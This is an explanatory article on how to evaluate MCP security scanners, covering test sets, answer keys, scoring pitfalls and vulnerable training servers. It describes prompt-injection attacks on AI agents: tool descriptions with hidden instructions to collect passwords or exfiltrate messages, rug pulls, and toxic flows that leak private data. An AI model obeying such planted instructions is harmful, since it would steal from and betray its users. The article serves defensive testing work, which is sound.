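# Test sets and ground truth for Model Context Protocol security scanners

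## What MCP scanners inspect and what counts as a correct answer

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets AI applications use outside programs and data. Anthropic introduced it in late 2024. By July 2026, the main libraries for building MCP software had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement. A program that offers tools, data or prompts through the protocol is called an MCP server. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports over 16,000 publicly available servers in August 2025. Community developers wrote most of them, and servers don't have to pass a standard review before release, as apps in a phone's app store do.

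Security scanners try to fill that gap. These programs inspect the definitions, code or configuration of MCP servers and report security findings, usually before the user connects anything. They do not block calls while the AI is working. A gateway, a different type of product, sits in the path of each call and can block it, as Agent Security Index's *MCP gateway vs MCP scanner* (2026) explains.

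Evaluators measure how well a scanner works by running it on a test set, a collection of servers or tools of which some are bad, and comparing its reports with an answer key. The ground truth is that key and the method used to produce it. Most of the difficulty in this field lies in the ground truth. Two careful evaluators can run the same scanner on the same tool and disagree about whether its alert was right, because they have different views of what the alert was supposed to mean.

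### How tool definitions reach the model

An MCP system consists of a host, its clients and the servers. The host is the AI application that the user runs, such as Claude Desktop or Visual Studio Code. For each server, the host creates a client that talks only to that server. A server may run on the user's machine or on the internet. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers; the host keeps the conversation and controls what passes between servers.

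Text from the servers still reaches the model through the listing step. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a definition for each tool, containing its name, a natural-language description, and an input schema for its parameters. The server may add annotations, which are short claims about how the tool behaves. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires clients to treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The host then combines the definitions from every connected server into one registry that the model can read, as the Model Context Protocol overview describes. When the user asks for something, the model picks a tool from the registry, the host routes the call to the right server, and the result is added to the conversation.

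The model's working context therefore includes text written by someone the user has never met. Tool poisoning exploits this by hiding instructions to the model inside a tool definition. Because the registry is shared, a poisoned description on one server can also change how the model uses another server's tools.

The specification lets a server change its tools over time and show different tools to callers with different permissions. A server needs no other ability to carry out a rug pull, in which it changes a tool after the user has approved it. A scanner that requests the tool list once, with one set of credentials, gets only what the server returns for that request.

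Much of a server never passes through the listing step. Zhao and colleagues divide a server into six components (metadata, configuration, start-up code, tools, resources and prompts) and split each tool into its definition, its internal logic and its output. They derive twelve categories of attack from these parts. A scanner that reads only tool definitions can directly inspect only one of these categories, tool metadata poisoning.

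### What each scanner reads

The security firm Invariant Labs first released Snyk Agent Scan under the name mcp-scan. The scanner finds the servers listed in the configuration files of the AI applications on a machine and retrieves their tool descriptions. It has to start local servers to do this, by executing whatever command the configuration contains, so Snyk advises running the scanner in a sandbox when a server is unfamiliar. Some checks run locally. For the rest, the scanner sends tool names, descriptions and server configurations, but not the server's source code, to Snyk's analysis service.

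Its output depends on the version. Releases up to 0.5.x give each finding an issue code. Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* lists codes for a prompt injection in a description, a description that refers to another server's tool, and instructions that interfere with what the agent is doing. It also lists milder warnings, including one for words such as "crucial" or "important" and one for a description that has changed since the last scan. From version 0.6, the program instead reports scored indicators for risks such as prompt injection, exposure to private data and destructive capabilities. The Snyk README reproduced in TypingMind's *Snyk Agent Scan* describes both series and marks 0.5.x for deprecation. Snyk made the same switch in version 1.1308.0 of its general command-line program.

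According to the same README, the scanner's two version lines call different releases of the analysis service, dated September 2025 and July 2026, so pinning the client version fixes only the part of the scanner that runs locally. The README also says that Snyk treats large-scale scanning through the standard service as abuse and blocks accounts for it. A benchmark of several thousand servers would therefore need a separate arrangement with Snyk, whose scanner is being tested.

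Version 4.3.0 of Cisco's *MCP Scanner* has three engines for checking tool definitions. One applies YARA rules, which are text patterns of the sort malware analysts write. Another has a language model of the user's choosing judge the definition. The third sends the definition to Cisco's cloud service, AI Defense. All three can also check prompts, resources and a server's general instructions. A separate behavioural engine reads source code, follows data from file to file, and uses a language model to compare the documentation in the code with what the code does. Cisco recommends the behavioural engine when the source code is available and the other three when it is not.

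Users can run the three definition engines alone or together, in seven possible combinations, and they also choose the model for the judge. Cisco lists GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet as models it has tested, and several others also work. A published figure for "Cisco MCP Scanner" is therefore ambiguous unless the version, engines and model are given. The scanner is unusually easy to test because it accepts a saved file of tool definitions in place of a live server, so evaluators can store the exact input and reuse it later.

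AI-Infra-Guard, from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, covers MCP along with other areas such as AI infrastructure and jailbreak testing. AppSec Santa's *AI-Infra-Guard*, which checked the project in November 2026, lists release 4.5.0 with 1,888 vulnerability rules for 130 AI components. Those rules appear to belong to the infrastructure check. According to Augment Code's *AI-Infra-Guard*, the MCP part scans servers from source code or a remote address for 14 categories of risk. In September 2025, Tencent Zhuque Lab reported that automated audits with the tool had found over 4,000 risks and flaws in thousands of MCP projects. Without an answer key, that total is not evidence that the tool is accurate or inaccurate.

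MCPSafetyScanner, a research tool, works differently from the other three. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP attacks and defences, describes it as a team of AI agents acting as hacker, auditor and supervisor. The agents probe a server by using its own tools, search knowledge bases for related threats, and write a report with suggested fixes. The scanner therefore examines the server's behaviour as well as its text. Because its output is prose, somebody has to decide whether a paragraph of the report matches an entry in the answer key.

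### Malicious, vulnerable, or risky by design

Scanners raise alerts about different kinds of things. A malicious server is one whose author intends harm. A vulnerable server is one whose author meant well but left a flaw that an attacker can exploit, such as code that passes text from the model straight into a system command. A risky capability is something potentially harmful that a tool is openly designed to do, such as run commands or delete files, with no malice or flaw involved.

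Wang and colleagues put agent hijacking, ordinary web flaws in servers, and supply-chain attacks in separate classes. Zhao and colleagues classify by intent. In their threat model, the attacker controls the server's code and documentation, and everyone else is honest. They also note that many servers with no malicious purpose come with launch settings that expose their users. Real scanners report all of these problems in one list of findings.

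An invented tool called `run_command` has the description "Runs a shell command in the project folder and returns the output." Its author is honest but forgot to restrict commands to that folder, so a command can reach files anywhere on the machine. The author then fixes this, and somebody else later publishes a copy of the fixed tool with a hidden instruction in the description for the model to collect the user's passwords first. The correct answer for each version depends on which definition the test set uses.

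| Version of `run_command` | Malicious? | Vulnerable? | Risky capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, folder limit missing from the code | No | Yes | Yes |
| Repaired | No | No | Yes |
| Repaired code, hidden instruction in the description | Yes | No | Yes |

A scanner that flags all three versions makes two mistakes if the answer key labels malice, two if it labels vulnerability, and none if it labels risk. The original and the repaired tool also have identical tool definitions. A scanner that reads only those definitions must give both tools the same verdict, so it will get one of them wrong if the answer key labels vulnerability. Better rules can't fix this, because the scanner's input is the same for both tools.

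Sample output in Cisco's documentation shows all three definition engines marking a tool called `execute_system_command` as unsafe with high severity. The YARA engine lists system access and command injection as the threats, and the LLM judge lists prompt injection and tool poisoning. The alert is plainly correct as a warning that the tool is powerful, but a claim that somebody poisoned the tool needs evidence from its description, not just its name. An evaluator who counts any alert on a command-running tool as a detected attack will credit the scanner with an ability to detect malice that it may not have.

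Snyk Agent Scan 0.6 moved to risk indicators, which shifts its focus toward what tools can do. Scoring a tool's destructive power is useful to users, but a test set that labels tools "poisoned" or "clean" does not measure this. Results from the versions that used issue codes also do not carry over to 0.6.

### Tools, servers, findings and sessions

Whoever builds a test set also has to decide whether to label individual tools or whole servers. Suppose a server offers ten tools, one of them poisoned, and the scanner flags a harmless tool but misses the poisoned one. If the evaluator labels tools, the scanner has missed one attack and raised one false alarm. If the evaluator labels servers, the same result counts as a correct detection because the scanner flagged a server that contains a poisoned tool. Server-level scoring can therefore reward an alert raised for the wrong reason, and only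 someone who reads the finding will notice.

Counting by server also raises the false alarm rate. If a scanner wrongly flags 2% of harmless tools, and each error is independent of the others, a harmless server with 20 tools has a chance of 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, of getting at least one false alert. The scanner's vendor could accurately report a rate of 2% per tool or 33% per server. Real errors cluster because the tools on one server often share wording, so the true per-server rate would probably be lower than 33%, but it would still be well above 2%.

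Findings are the most awkward unit to count because one problem can produce several. One poisoned description may trigger three of Agent Scan's older issue codes, for the injection, for the interference with the agent and for a suspicious word. Counting these as three correct alerts makes the scanner look more precise than counting them as one. The answer key therefore needs a matching rule that states when a finding corresponds to a listed problem and how to treat extra findings.

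An attacker can sometimes do harm by using together tools that are each benign, a combination that Invariant Labs calls a "toxic flow". Its main example needs a tool that brings in untrusted content (a web page, say), a tool that reads private data, and a tool that can send information out. An instruction planted in the web page makes the agent fetch the private data and send it away. The issue reference notes that one tool can fill all of these roles. A Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post on tool annotations says more generally that the risk profile "is a property of the session", since users routinely combine tools from several servers. A test set can count a toxic-flow warning as correct if it labels sessions, meaning whole sets of servers connected at once, but it will count every such warning as a false alarm if it labels tools one at a time.

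Scanners give no answer on some items. The server may fail to start or take longer than Agent Scan's default limit of ten seconds, or the analysis service may be unreachable. The user may also decline to let the scanner contact the server, in which case the scanner records the refusal and moves on. If the evaluator counts these cases as "no alert", a harmless server that crashed is scored as a correct answer and a malicious one as a miss. It is better to report the number of these cases separately.

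### The scores

With definitions and units fixed, each item falls into one of four cells, which together make up the confusion matrix.

| | Scanner raises an alert | Scanner raises no alert |
|---|---|---|
| Bad, according to the ground truth | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Harmless, according to the ground truth | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

The usual scores are ratios of these cells:

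- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of truly bad items that the scanner flags. One minus recall is the false negative rate.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the scanner's alerts that are correct.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless items that the scanner wrongly flags.
- False alert share = FP / (TP + FP), the share of alerts that are wrong. It equals one minus precision.

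People often report the false alert share as the "false positive rate". The false alert share is the number of false positives divided by the number of alerts, while the false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of harmless items. The two can differ greatly.

In a hypothetical registry of 1,000 tools, 20 are poisoned and 980 are harmless. A scanner flags 18 of the poisoned tools, a recall of 90%, and 49 of the harmless ones, a false positive rate of 5%. Both rates look good, but 49 of the scanner's 67 alerts are wrong, a false alert share of 73%.

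The high share of false alerts came from the mix of items, in particular the prevalence, which is the share of bad items in the population being scanned and was 2% here. On a test set of 500 poisoned and 500 harmless tools, the same scanner, with the same recall and false positive rate, would raise 450 correct alerts and 25 wrong ones, so only about 5% of its alerts would be false. Recall and the false positive rate can carry over from one mix to another if the items are of similar difficulty, but precision changes with the prevalence. It may be much lower among public servers, where attacks are much rarer than 2%.

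When a scanner gives scores or combines engines, the evaluator must also decide what counts as an alert. For Agent Scan 0.6, this means choosing a score cut-off, and changing the cut-off can change the confusion matrix. For Cisco's engines, it means deciding whether one positive verdict is enough or the engines must agree. Accepting any single positive verdict gives recall and a false positive rate at least as high as requiring agreement does. The two rates should be read together, because a scanner that flags everything has perfect recall.

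### Where the answers come from

Test-set builders have roughly four ways to establish that an item is bad, and they often combine them.

The simplest way to establish a correct answer is to plant the flaw. Snyk's repository includes a deliberately vulnerable demonstration server, and Zhao and colleagues wrote working malicious servers for each of their twelve categories. Whoever plants a flaw knows exactly what it is and where it is, so the positive labels are about as certain as they can be. But the test covers only attacks that person could think of. If the same person also wrote the scanner, the test shows that the scanner does what they intended, which is useful to them but is little evidence of how it handles anyone else's attacks.

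Some test items can be copied from published attacks. Wang and colleagues describe one, disclosed by Invariant Labs, in which a daily trivia tool was changed to send the user's WhatsApp history to an attacker's phone number. Copying such an attack makes the test more realistic, but the scanner's makers can read the same disclosure and write a rule for it. Detecting the attack may then show only that they did so, which is a form of leakage, where test items were available while the rules were being made.

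For servers found in the wild, a reviewer usually has to read the definition or the code and decide on the correct answer. This is the only practical method for a large collection of public servers, but it is also the most likely to confuse malice, flaws and capabilities, since a reviewer without written criteria will not keep them separate. Reviewers also miss some attacks, which then go into the answer key as harmless, so a scanner that finds one is wrongly marked down. When the reviewer is a language model, a scanner with an LLM judge may agree with the key because the two models share the same habits, including the same blind spots.

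The remaining way to label a server is to run it, connect it to a model, and observe what happens. If the model reads a private file and sends it to a stranger, few people will dispute the label. But Zhao and colleagues found that the success of their attacks depended jointly on the design of the host, the safety training of the model, and the awareness of the user. A poisoned description that one model obeys may fail against a newer one, which would change a label based on observed harm from bad to harmless, but not a label based on the author's intent, even though the server is the same. Observing harm settles the label, but a run without harm may only mean that the trigger never came up, or that the server had not yet made the change its author was planning.

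## Deliberately vulnerable training servers

Security teachers plant flaws in servers so that learners can practice attacks safely. Several such servers now exist for MCP. They are free, run on a laptop and come with written solutions, so people also use them to test scanners.

A widely copied example is harishsg993010's *Damn Vulnerable Model Context Protocol (DVMCP)*, whose name echoes the Damn Vulnerable Web Application, an older practice website with planted flaws. Harish Santhanalakshmi Ganesan (harishsg993010) created the repository on 16 April 2025 and built it with the AI coding products Cursor and Manus. It contains ten challenges at three levels of difficulty, each on its own network port. The learner connects an AI application to one of them and tries to make the model reveal a planted secret. harishsg993010's *Challenges Guide* gives the flaw, the objective and some hints for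 each challenge, and separate documents give the full solutions. Augment Code's *Damn Vulnerable Model Context Protocol (DVMCP)* lists 1,300 GitHub stars for the project and suggests running scanners against it and comparing their reports with the solutions.

### Where the evidence lies in the ten challenges

Whether that comparison is fair depends on what the scanner examines. The table separates scanners that read definitions (Snyk Agent Scan and Cisco's three definition engines) from those that read code (Cisco's behavioural engine) and those that call the tools (MCPSafetyScanner).

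| Challenge | What is wrong | Where the evidence lies | What could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic prompt injection | A notes resource repeats the caller's text to the model unfiltered | Source code; output, if the tester sends such text | Code reader, prober |
| 2. Tool poisoning | Both tool descriptions contain hidden instructions | First listing | Definition reader |
| 3. Excessive permissions | File tools reach beyond the public folder | Source code; output | Code reader, prober |
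| 4. Rug pull | A weather tool rewrites its own description on the third call | Source code; perhaps a later listing | Code reader; definition reader that scans again after the calls |
| 5. Tool shadowing | One of two calculator tools has hidden instructions in its description | First listing | Definition reader |
| 6. Indirect prompt injection | A document tool passes on whatever the document contains | Source code; output, if the tester supplies a hostile document | Code reader, prober |
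| 7. Token theft | Tools print access tokens in replies, error messages and logs | Source code; output | Code reader, prober |
| 8. Malicious code execution | Tools run any code or command without a sandbox | First listing for the capability; source code for the missing limits | Definition reader (capability only), code reader, prober |
| 9. Remote access | Network tools put the caller's text into system commands | Source code; output | Code reader, prober |
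| 10. Multi-vector attack | Five flaws, two of them hidden instructions in descriptions | First listing, source code and output | Each type finds part of it |

A scanner that reads each server's definitions once can find hidden instructions in only three of the ten challenges (2, 5 and 10). It can also warn about challenge 8, where the tools' names show that they run code and shell commands. Three or four out of ten may therefore be the best score such a scanner can legitimately get. According to the solutions, none of the ten flaws is in the AI application's configuration file, so the set doesn't test configuration checks.

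The challenges also mix different kinds of problem. Numbers 2, 4, 5 and 10 are malicious, because they contain text written to deceive the model. Numbers 1, 3, 6, 7 and 9 are vulnerable servers with no hostile text in them. In harishsg993010's *Challenge 1* the attacker has to supply the malicious instruction, and in harishsg993010's *Challenge 6* the attacker has to supply the uploaded document. A scanner built only to detect malicious servers should not flag either.

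### Errors in the answer key

Some of the solutions are unreliable as ground truth. Challenge 5 is supposed to demonstrate tool shadowing, where a tool from one server takes the place of another server's tool with the same name. But according to the *Challenge 5* guide, the two calculators have different names "for demonstration purposes". Both tools also come from one combined server. A scanner that checks for name collisions would correctly find none. A scanner that reports a hidden instruction would also be correct, but that finding has little to do with shadowing.

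The rug pull in harishsg993010's *Challenge 4* may not reach the client, depending on the MCP library. The code replaces the weather function's documentation string while the server is running. If the library copies the string only once, when the server starts, every later listing will still contain the original description, and a scanner that reports no change will be correct. Before counting a scanner's failure to report a change as a miss, an evaluator should save the listing before the first call and again after the third, and check whether the two differ.

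The solution to harishsg993010's *Challenge 10* lists command injection in a diagnostic tool, but the code it quotes uses the caller's input only to look up a ready-made command in a table. Unless the table includes the caller's text, an unknown value can't reach the system shell, and the attack in the solution would fail. A careful code reader might therefore report no command injection and be marked down.

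The guides also offer repaired code that could serve as harmless controls, but two of the repairs leave the tool unsafe. The improved version of challenge 6 no longer shows the document to the model, but it still puts the caller's file name into a path and writes to it, so a crafted name can place a file outside the upload folder. The repair in the *Challenge 8* guide runs the caller's Python code inside the server's process and limits it to a short list of permitted functions, but Python code can get around that limit. A scanner that flags either repair is right, but a test set that labels the repairs harmless would count the finding as a false positive.

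### Text that gives the answer away

The source code quoted in the *Challenge 3* guide has comments beginning with "VULNERABILITY" directly above the faulty lines, and each comment explains the fault. The code for challenges 6 to 10 has them too, including at the lines that build commands in harishsg993010's *Challenge 9* and the lines that print tokens in harishsg993010's *Challenge 7*. A language model judging this code can read the answers in the comments, which real attackers wouldn't provide.

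Scanners that read only definitions also get clues. Challenge 4 has a tool called `reset_challenge`, and challenge 10 has a tool whose name begins with `malicious_`. Challenge 5 has a resource that explains the exercise, and its address begins with "challenge". In the *Challenge 2* guide, the hidden text is inside tags labelled "important" and "hidden". The word check in older versions of Agent Scan could raise an alert on the "important" tag alone.

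The planted text in another training server is even more obvious. PolicyLayer reproduces a calculator description from the Insecure Model Context Protocol project in which the planted text is labeled as a hidden instruction that the model can see but the user cannot.

Evaluators can measure how much these clues matter by stripping the comments, renaming the tools and folders, removing the tags while keeping the instruction, and rerunning the same scanner version with the same settings. If the alerts disappear, the scanner was responding to the clues.

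### Why a score on DVMCP means little

The *Solution Guides* page indexes walkthroughs for learners but doesn't list the findings a scanner should report, so evaluators have to make their own lists. Counting challenges gives ten items. Counting every tool or resource that the solutions describe as flawed gives 22, including three each in challenges 7, 8 and 9 and five in challenge 10. A scanner that only reads definitions and finds every hidden instruction in the first listing scores 3 out of 10 by the first count and 5 out of 22 by the second.

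Both counts leave some tools without a label. Challenge 9 has five tools, and its solution explains flaws in three of them. One of the other two scans network ports. If a security scanner flags that tool, the evaluator can't tell from the guide whether to record a correct alert, a false one, or a warning about a risky capability.

The missing labels matter because a false positive rate can only be measured on harmless items. Challenge 2 has no harmless tools. Challenges 4, 5 and 10 contain a few tools with ordinary descriptions, but nobody has checked and labelled them as controls. A scanner that flagged every tool would therefore pass all ten challenges.

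Leakage is also likely, since the payloads and their explanations have been public since April 2025. A language model used as a judge may have been trained on the solutions.

Even without leakage, the set is too small to measure recall precisely. If the three challenges with hidden instructions in the first listing were a random sample of real attacks of that type, a scanner with a recall of only 37% would still catch all three about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Under the same assumption, a scanner with a recall of 74% would catch all ten challenges about as often. The challenges are also not a random sample, since one author chose them to be instructive.

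### Other teaching servers

A separate project has the same short name, so "tested on DVMCP" is ambiguous. Kyze-Labs' *Damn Vulnerable MCP Server (DVMCP)* simulates a company with six departments, 28 listed tools and 38 challenges in 19 categories. The tool descriptions Kyze-Labs lists mostly read like those of ordinary business software. One tool searches code repositories and, according to its description, returns results that include deploy keys, which are credentials for releasing software. Another tool isn't in the listing, and learners have to find it and call it directly.

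Most of its challenges require the learner to send crafted input to a tool or combine several tools to extract data. Only one challenge is labelled tool poisoning and one a rug pull, so a scanner that reads tool definitions has little to find. The server also has four difficulty settings that change how the tools behave. The beginner setting checks no input, while the expert setting imitates a firewall and adds approval delays. A scanner that probes the running server may therefore succeed at one setting and fail at another, but one that reads the code gets the same files each time. Users can also run each department as its own server, which changes the count for anyone who scores by server.

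The security company Appsecco publishes a lab that tl;dr sec's *Vulnerable MCP Labs, Pathfinding.cloud, Prompt Injection Taxonomy* describes as nine vulnerable MCP servers for practising penetration tests. Each server has its own directory and explanatory file, according to SourcePulse's *vulnerable-mcp-servers-lab*. ReversingLabs says the lab is for training and research into common failures of MCP servers and tool integrations.

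Some newer labs include repaired versions or lists of their flaws that an evaluator could use. *MCPGoat* has 26 challenges at three levels, each with a fixed "Secure" version against which every documented exploit fails. *MCP Security Lab* pairs seven deliberate flaws with their repairs and follows the July 2026 version of the MCP specification. An evaluator can use these pairs to test whether a scanner flags the flawed version and does not flag the repaired one. They work best for scanners that read code or probe servers, since a repair may not show in the tool's definition, as with `run_command`. *Vulnerable MCP Server* numbers its flaws up to V-14 and gives each a type and severity, which is close to a list of expected findings. *MCP Security Lab & Guardrail Tool*, built to evaluate scanners, lists 24 expected findings for its 11 servers, set in advance.

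### What happened with web scanners

Testers of web scanners had already faced the same choice. A web scanner follows the links on a site, sends crafted input to each form, and looks for signs of a flaw in the replies. Doupé, Cova and Vigna (2010), in *Why Johnny Can't Pentest*, wanted an application that had clearly defined flaws, could be customised, and resembled real sites. They rejected practice applications such as WebGoat because these were designed for education rather than realistic testing, and SiteGenerator because it was so well known that scanner makers might have tuned their products to it. An old version of a real program was also unsuitable, because nobody knows all its flaws and a scanner's false negative rate therefore can't be calculated.

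WackoPicko is a working photo-sharing site with 16 planted flaws. Eleven commercial and open-source scanners, each run on it in three configurations, missed many classes of flaw completely. Reaching a flaw was as hard as recognising it, and a scanner can't detect flaws on a page it never reaches. The MCP counterparts of these hard-to-reach pages are the tool that Kyze-Labs leaves out of its listing and the description that changes only after three calls.

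WackoPicko then became a well-known target. Doupé and colleagues released it publicly, and Acunetix, a scanner vendor, advertised its first place in their comparison. Lis later noted, in a bachelor's thesis at the University of Stuttgart, that many of the tests behind reported improvements in web scanners used well-known applications. In *State of the art automated black-box web application vulnerability testing*, Bau, Bursztein and colleagues (2010) took a different precaution, using common applications as well as a custom one. According to Bau's slides, *State of the Art*, one goal of the study was to find out how well scanners' tests represent flaws in the wild.

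The OWASP Benchmark, a large set of small Java test programs from a web security foundation, addresses the lack of controls by including cases that look vulnerable but are safe, which make up about half of the set. A tool's score is its recall minus its false positive rate, so a tool that flags everything scores zero.

*A Comprehensive Study on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Android* (2024) reports no significant difference in how code scanners performed on synthetic and real-world benchmarks. It attributes this to both sets consisting mainly of flaws that appear as recognisable patterns in the use of sensitive functions. Command injection and path traversal, where a caller reaches files outside the permitted folder, are flaws of this type, and they are common in MCP software. Together with remote code execution, they account for most of the 24 validated vulnerabilities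 in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). So results on challenges 3 and 9 may carry over to real servers if testers first remove the comments. There is less reason to expect this for tool poisoning, because an attacker can freely rephrase a hidden instruction, while unsafe code still has to call the dangerous function.

### What a pass shows

A scanner that flags challenge 2 can connect to a server, retrieve its definitions and recognise a blatant published payload. This check is particularly useful for a scanner that depends on a remote analysis service or a user-chosen language model, since either can fail without the user noticing. Developers can also rerun the challenges after each release to check that an update hasn't broken a rule.

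A scanner's failure on a training server can be more informative than its success. If a scanner advertises detection of tool poisoning but reports nothing after reading the definitions in challenge 2, it will probably miss better-disguised instructions too. Before counting a miss, the evaluator needs to confirm that the server started and that the scanner received the poisoned text. The published result should give the project, the commit, the scanner version and settings, and the wording of each alert, so that readers can check whether the scanner flagged the poisoned description or only a tool with "malicious" in its name.

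## Test sets written by scanner makers, and their head-to-head runs

A training server comes with lessons for a learner but no list of the alerts a scanner should raise. Scanner makers need such a list to check each new rule, so many write their own fixtures, which are small servers, files or configurations that test whether a scanner produces the expected result. Some publish their scanner's score. A few also run rival scanners on the same fixtures and publish a ranking, usually with their own product at the top.

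### The windshock lab

The most complete of these rankings comes from *MCP Security Lab & Guardrail Tool*, the lab with 24 expected findings. Its maker, the GitHub user windshock, also wrote mcp-guard, one of the scanners in the ranking. Three of the lab's 11 servers are harmless, including one hard negative, a safe server that resembles an attack. The other eight contain flaws such as unrestricted file access, missing authentication, and a web request function that an attacker can point at other machines.

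| Scanner and what it examined | Expected findings reported (of 24) | False alerts | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mcp-guard, source code and running server | 24 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| mcp-guard, source code only | 23 | 0 | 95.8% | 100% |
| mcp-guard, running server only | 15 | 0 | 62.5% | 100% |
| Snyk's scanner, under its older name mcp-scan | 4 | 8 | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner, YARA engine only | 1 | 1 | 4.2% | 50% |
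| MCPScan, a separate tool that traces data through source code | 0 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

Most of the gap comes from differences in scope. By windshock's own account, mcp-guard looks for missing protections, while the Cisco engine looks for malicious text and Snyk's scanner for manipulative descriptions. According to the README, the lab is outside the Cisco engine's scope. Only two of the eight flawed servers contain tool poisoning. The Cisco engine's 4.2% recall therefore comes from a test made up mostly of unintentional flaws, and it gives little idea of how often the engine catches a poisoned description.

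The choice of engine widened the gap further. Cisco recommends its behavioural engine when source code is available, as it is in this lab, but windshock ran only the YARA engine, which works without an API key. So only mcp-guard read the code. Two of the flawed servers also use an older connection method, and Cisco's scanner can't retrieve a tool list over it. mcp-guard falls back on plain web requests for these servers. The flaws on both appear as misses in the Cisco row, although the scanner had no tool definitions to examine.

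Scores also depend on the matching rule. The answer key uses mcp-guard's own labels, such as `authless_endpoint`, so someone has to translate the rivals' alerts into those terms before scoring them. Block's *Proof, Not Promises* shows how much matching can distort scores. Block, a payments company, built benchmrk, a program for scoring code scanners, and used it to investigate why one known flaw in a web application had gone unreported. Three configurations of the code scanner CodeQL all scored zero. When reviewers read the unmatched alerts, they found that CodeQL had reported the flaw in a shared helper function, while the answer key listed only the four places that call the function. After they added the helper's location to the key, all three configurations had perfect recall without a rerun.

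MCPScan's zero could have a similar cause. Its four alerts count as false, but only checking each one against the code would show whether they flag real flaws under other names. windshock reports elsewhere that mcp-guard and MCPScan have no finding categories in common, yet mcp-guard has `command_exec` and MCPScan has `detect-command-execution`.

Mcp-guard's count of zero false alerts presumably excludes those that the scoring tolerates. The key lists these for each server, and they include warnings on the harmless servers about the default authentication settings of FastMCP, a library for building servers.

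### The same scanner on other people's software

windshock then ran the scanners on material that did not come from the lab. The first batch consisted of unmodified releases of Flowise and Upsonic, two frameworks for building AI agents that connect to MCP servers. mcp-guard gave its most severe verdict, "block", to all four releases, but nobody had written expected findings for them, so the verdicts can't be scored.

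One part of this test has a checked answer. The scanners reported no difference between the older and newer releases of Upsonic. windshock compared the relevant file in both releases and found that the newer one only adds a printed security warning. The function that prepares launch commands was identical, so a scanner that reported a fix would have been wrong.

The second batch was ten configuration files, which tell a host which servers to connect to and what command starts each local one. Five used tricks from two vulnerabilities published in 2026, in which the command starts a permitted program but its arguments make that program run the attacker's code. The other five followed the official documentation of the two frameworks. mcp-guard blocked all five malicious configurations, but also four of the five legitimate ones. Cisco's YARA engine and Snyk's scanner missed all five malicious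 configurations. Cisco's engine flagged none of the legitimate ones, and Snyk's scanner flagged one or two.

The labels on the malicious side are strong, because windshock extracted the checking function from Upsonic 0.72.0 and ran six such commands through it, all of which it accepted. The labels on the honest side are reasonable too, since the frameworks' documentation recommends those settings.

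A perfect score in the lab is compatible with this result because the lab contained very little that could expose the problem. According to windshock, the configuration check flags any local launch command. Every local MCP server needs one, so the rule catches all malicious launch commands and nearly all harmless ones. The lab's three harmless items are servers, so they don't test how a scanner treats ordinary configuration files. Three is also a very small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags 63% of harmless servers would still raise no false alerts on three of them about one time in twenty.

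The results on the ten configurations also don't show that mcp-guard can tell malicious configurations from honest ones. In windshock's run, it let through only one configuration, which was honest. A scanner that blocked nine of the ten at random would get the same result half the time. If the 80% false positive rate held among ordinary users and one configuration in 100 were malicious, mcp-guard would raise about 79 false alerts for each correct one.

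### Other makers' scorecards

mcpvuln matches fixed patterns in source code without using a language model. Its maker ships the same demonstration server twice, once with flaws and once repaired, which tests whether the scanner stops complaining after a repair. On a frozen set of 22 documented flaws, version 0.3.0 found 19, missed three and raised no false alerts. Two of the misses were among the four flaws in how agents trust and direct one another. A second set of 16 newer flaws covers types published in 2025 and 2026, and the scanner found all 16. But fourteen of its 44 rules mirror vulnerabilities from those same years, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the rules work as written.

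The maker also runs mcpvuln on 285,463 lines of officially maintained MCP code and treats every finding there as a possible false positive. Version 0.1.0 produced 3,642 findings, version 0.2.0 produced 23, and version 0.3.0, with fourteen more rules, produced 38. Much of the improvement is probably real, but the maker tested every version on the same code. If the maker tuned the rules by reading these findings, the false-positive rate on unfamiliar code will be higher.

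Sentinel Scan, a command-line scanner by the developer Ranadhir19, also works without a language model. Blanco (2026), in *Seguridad servidores MCP*, reports that it gave 18 correct alerts, no false alerts and no misses on 32 labelled cases. The other 14 cases are therefore harmless, and they are harder than the usual controls because they include a near miss for each rule. A separate demonstration has two decoys, a tool that tells the model to disregard old cached results and a security tool that quotes an injection in its documentation. The scanner flags neither. A scanner that looks only for suspicious words would probably flag both, so they are a harder test than an ordinary calculator tool.

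*A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a scan that Workloft runs every day on the servers its own agents use. The program checks tool definitions for hidden instructions and, to catch rug pulls, compares each tool's fingerprint with that of the approved version. It caught all 20 planted attacks and flagged none of 42 real tools. The makers say that avoiding false alerts was harder than detecting attacks, because legitimate tool definitions also contain instructions on when the model should use the tool.

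If a scanner wrongly flags a share *p* of harmless tools, and each error is independent, the chance of no false alerts on *n* tools is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of no false alerts is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 6.9% for 42 tools. Workloft's result of zero errors in 42 therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, a false positive rate above about 7%. A rate just below that limit would still be a nuisance, because it would produce at least one false alert about 76% of the time on a server with 20 harmless tools.

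PkgRadar's *Accuracy* page reports a larger sample. PkgRadar scans software packages, not tool definitions, but its 157 harmless test packages include MCP servers and other programs that set off naive rules. It flagged none of the 157.

| Scanner | Harmless items tested | False alerts | Highest false positive rate consistent with this (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mcp-guard, in its own lab | 3 servers | 0 | 63% |
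| Sentinel Scan | 14 cases | 0 | 19% |
| Workloft's scan | 42 tools | 0 | 6.9% |
| PkgRadar | 157 packages | 0 | 1.9% |

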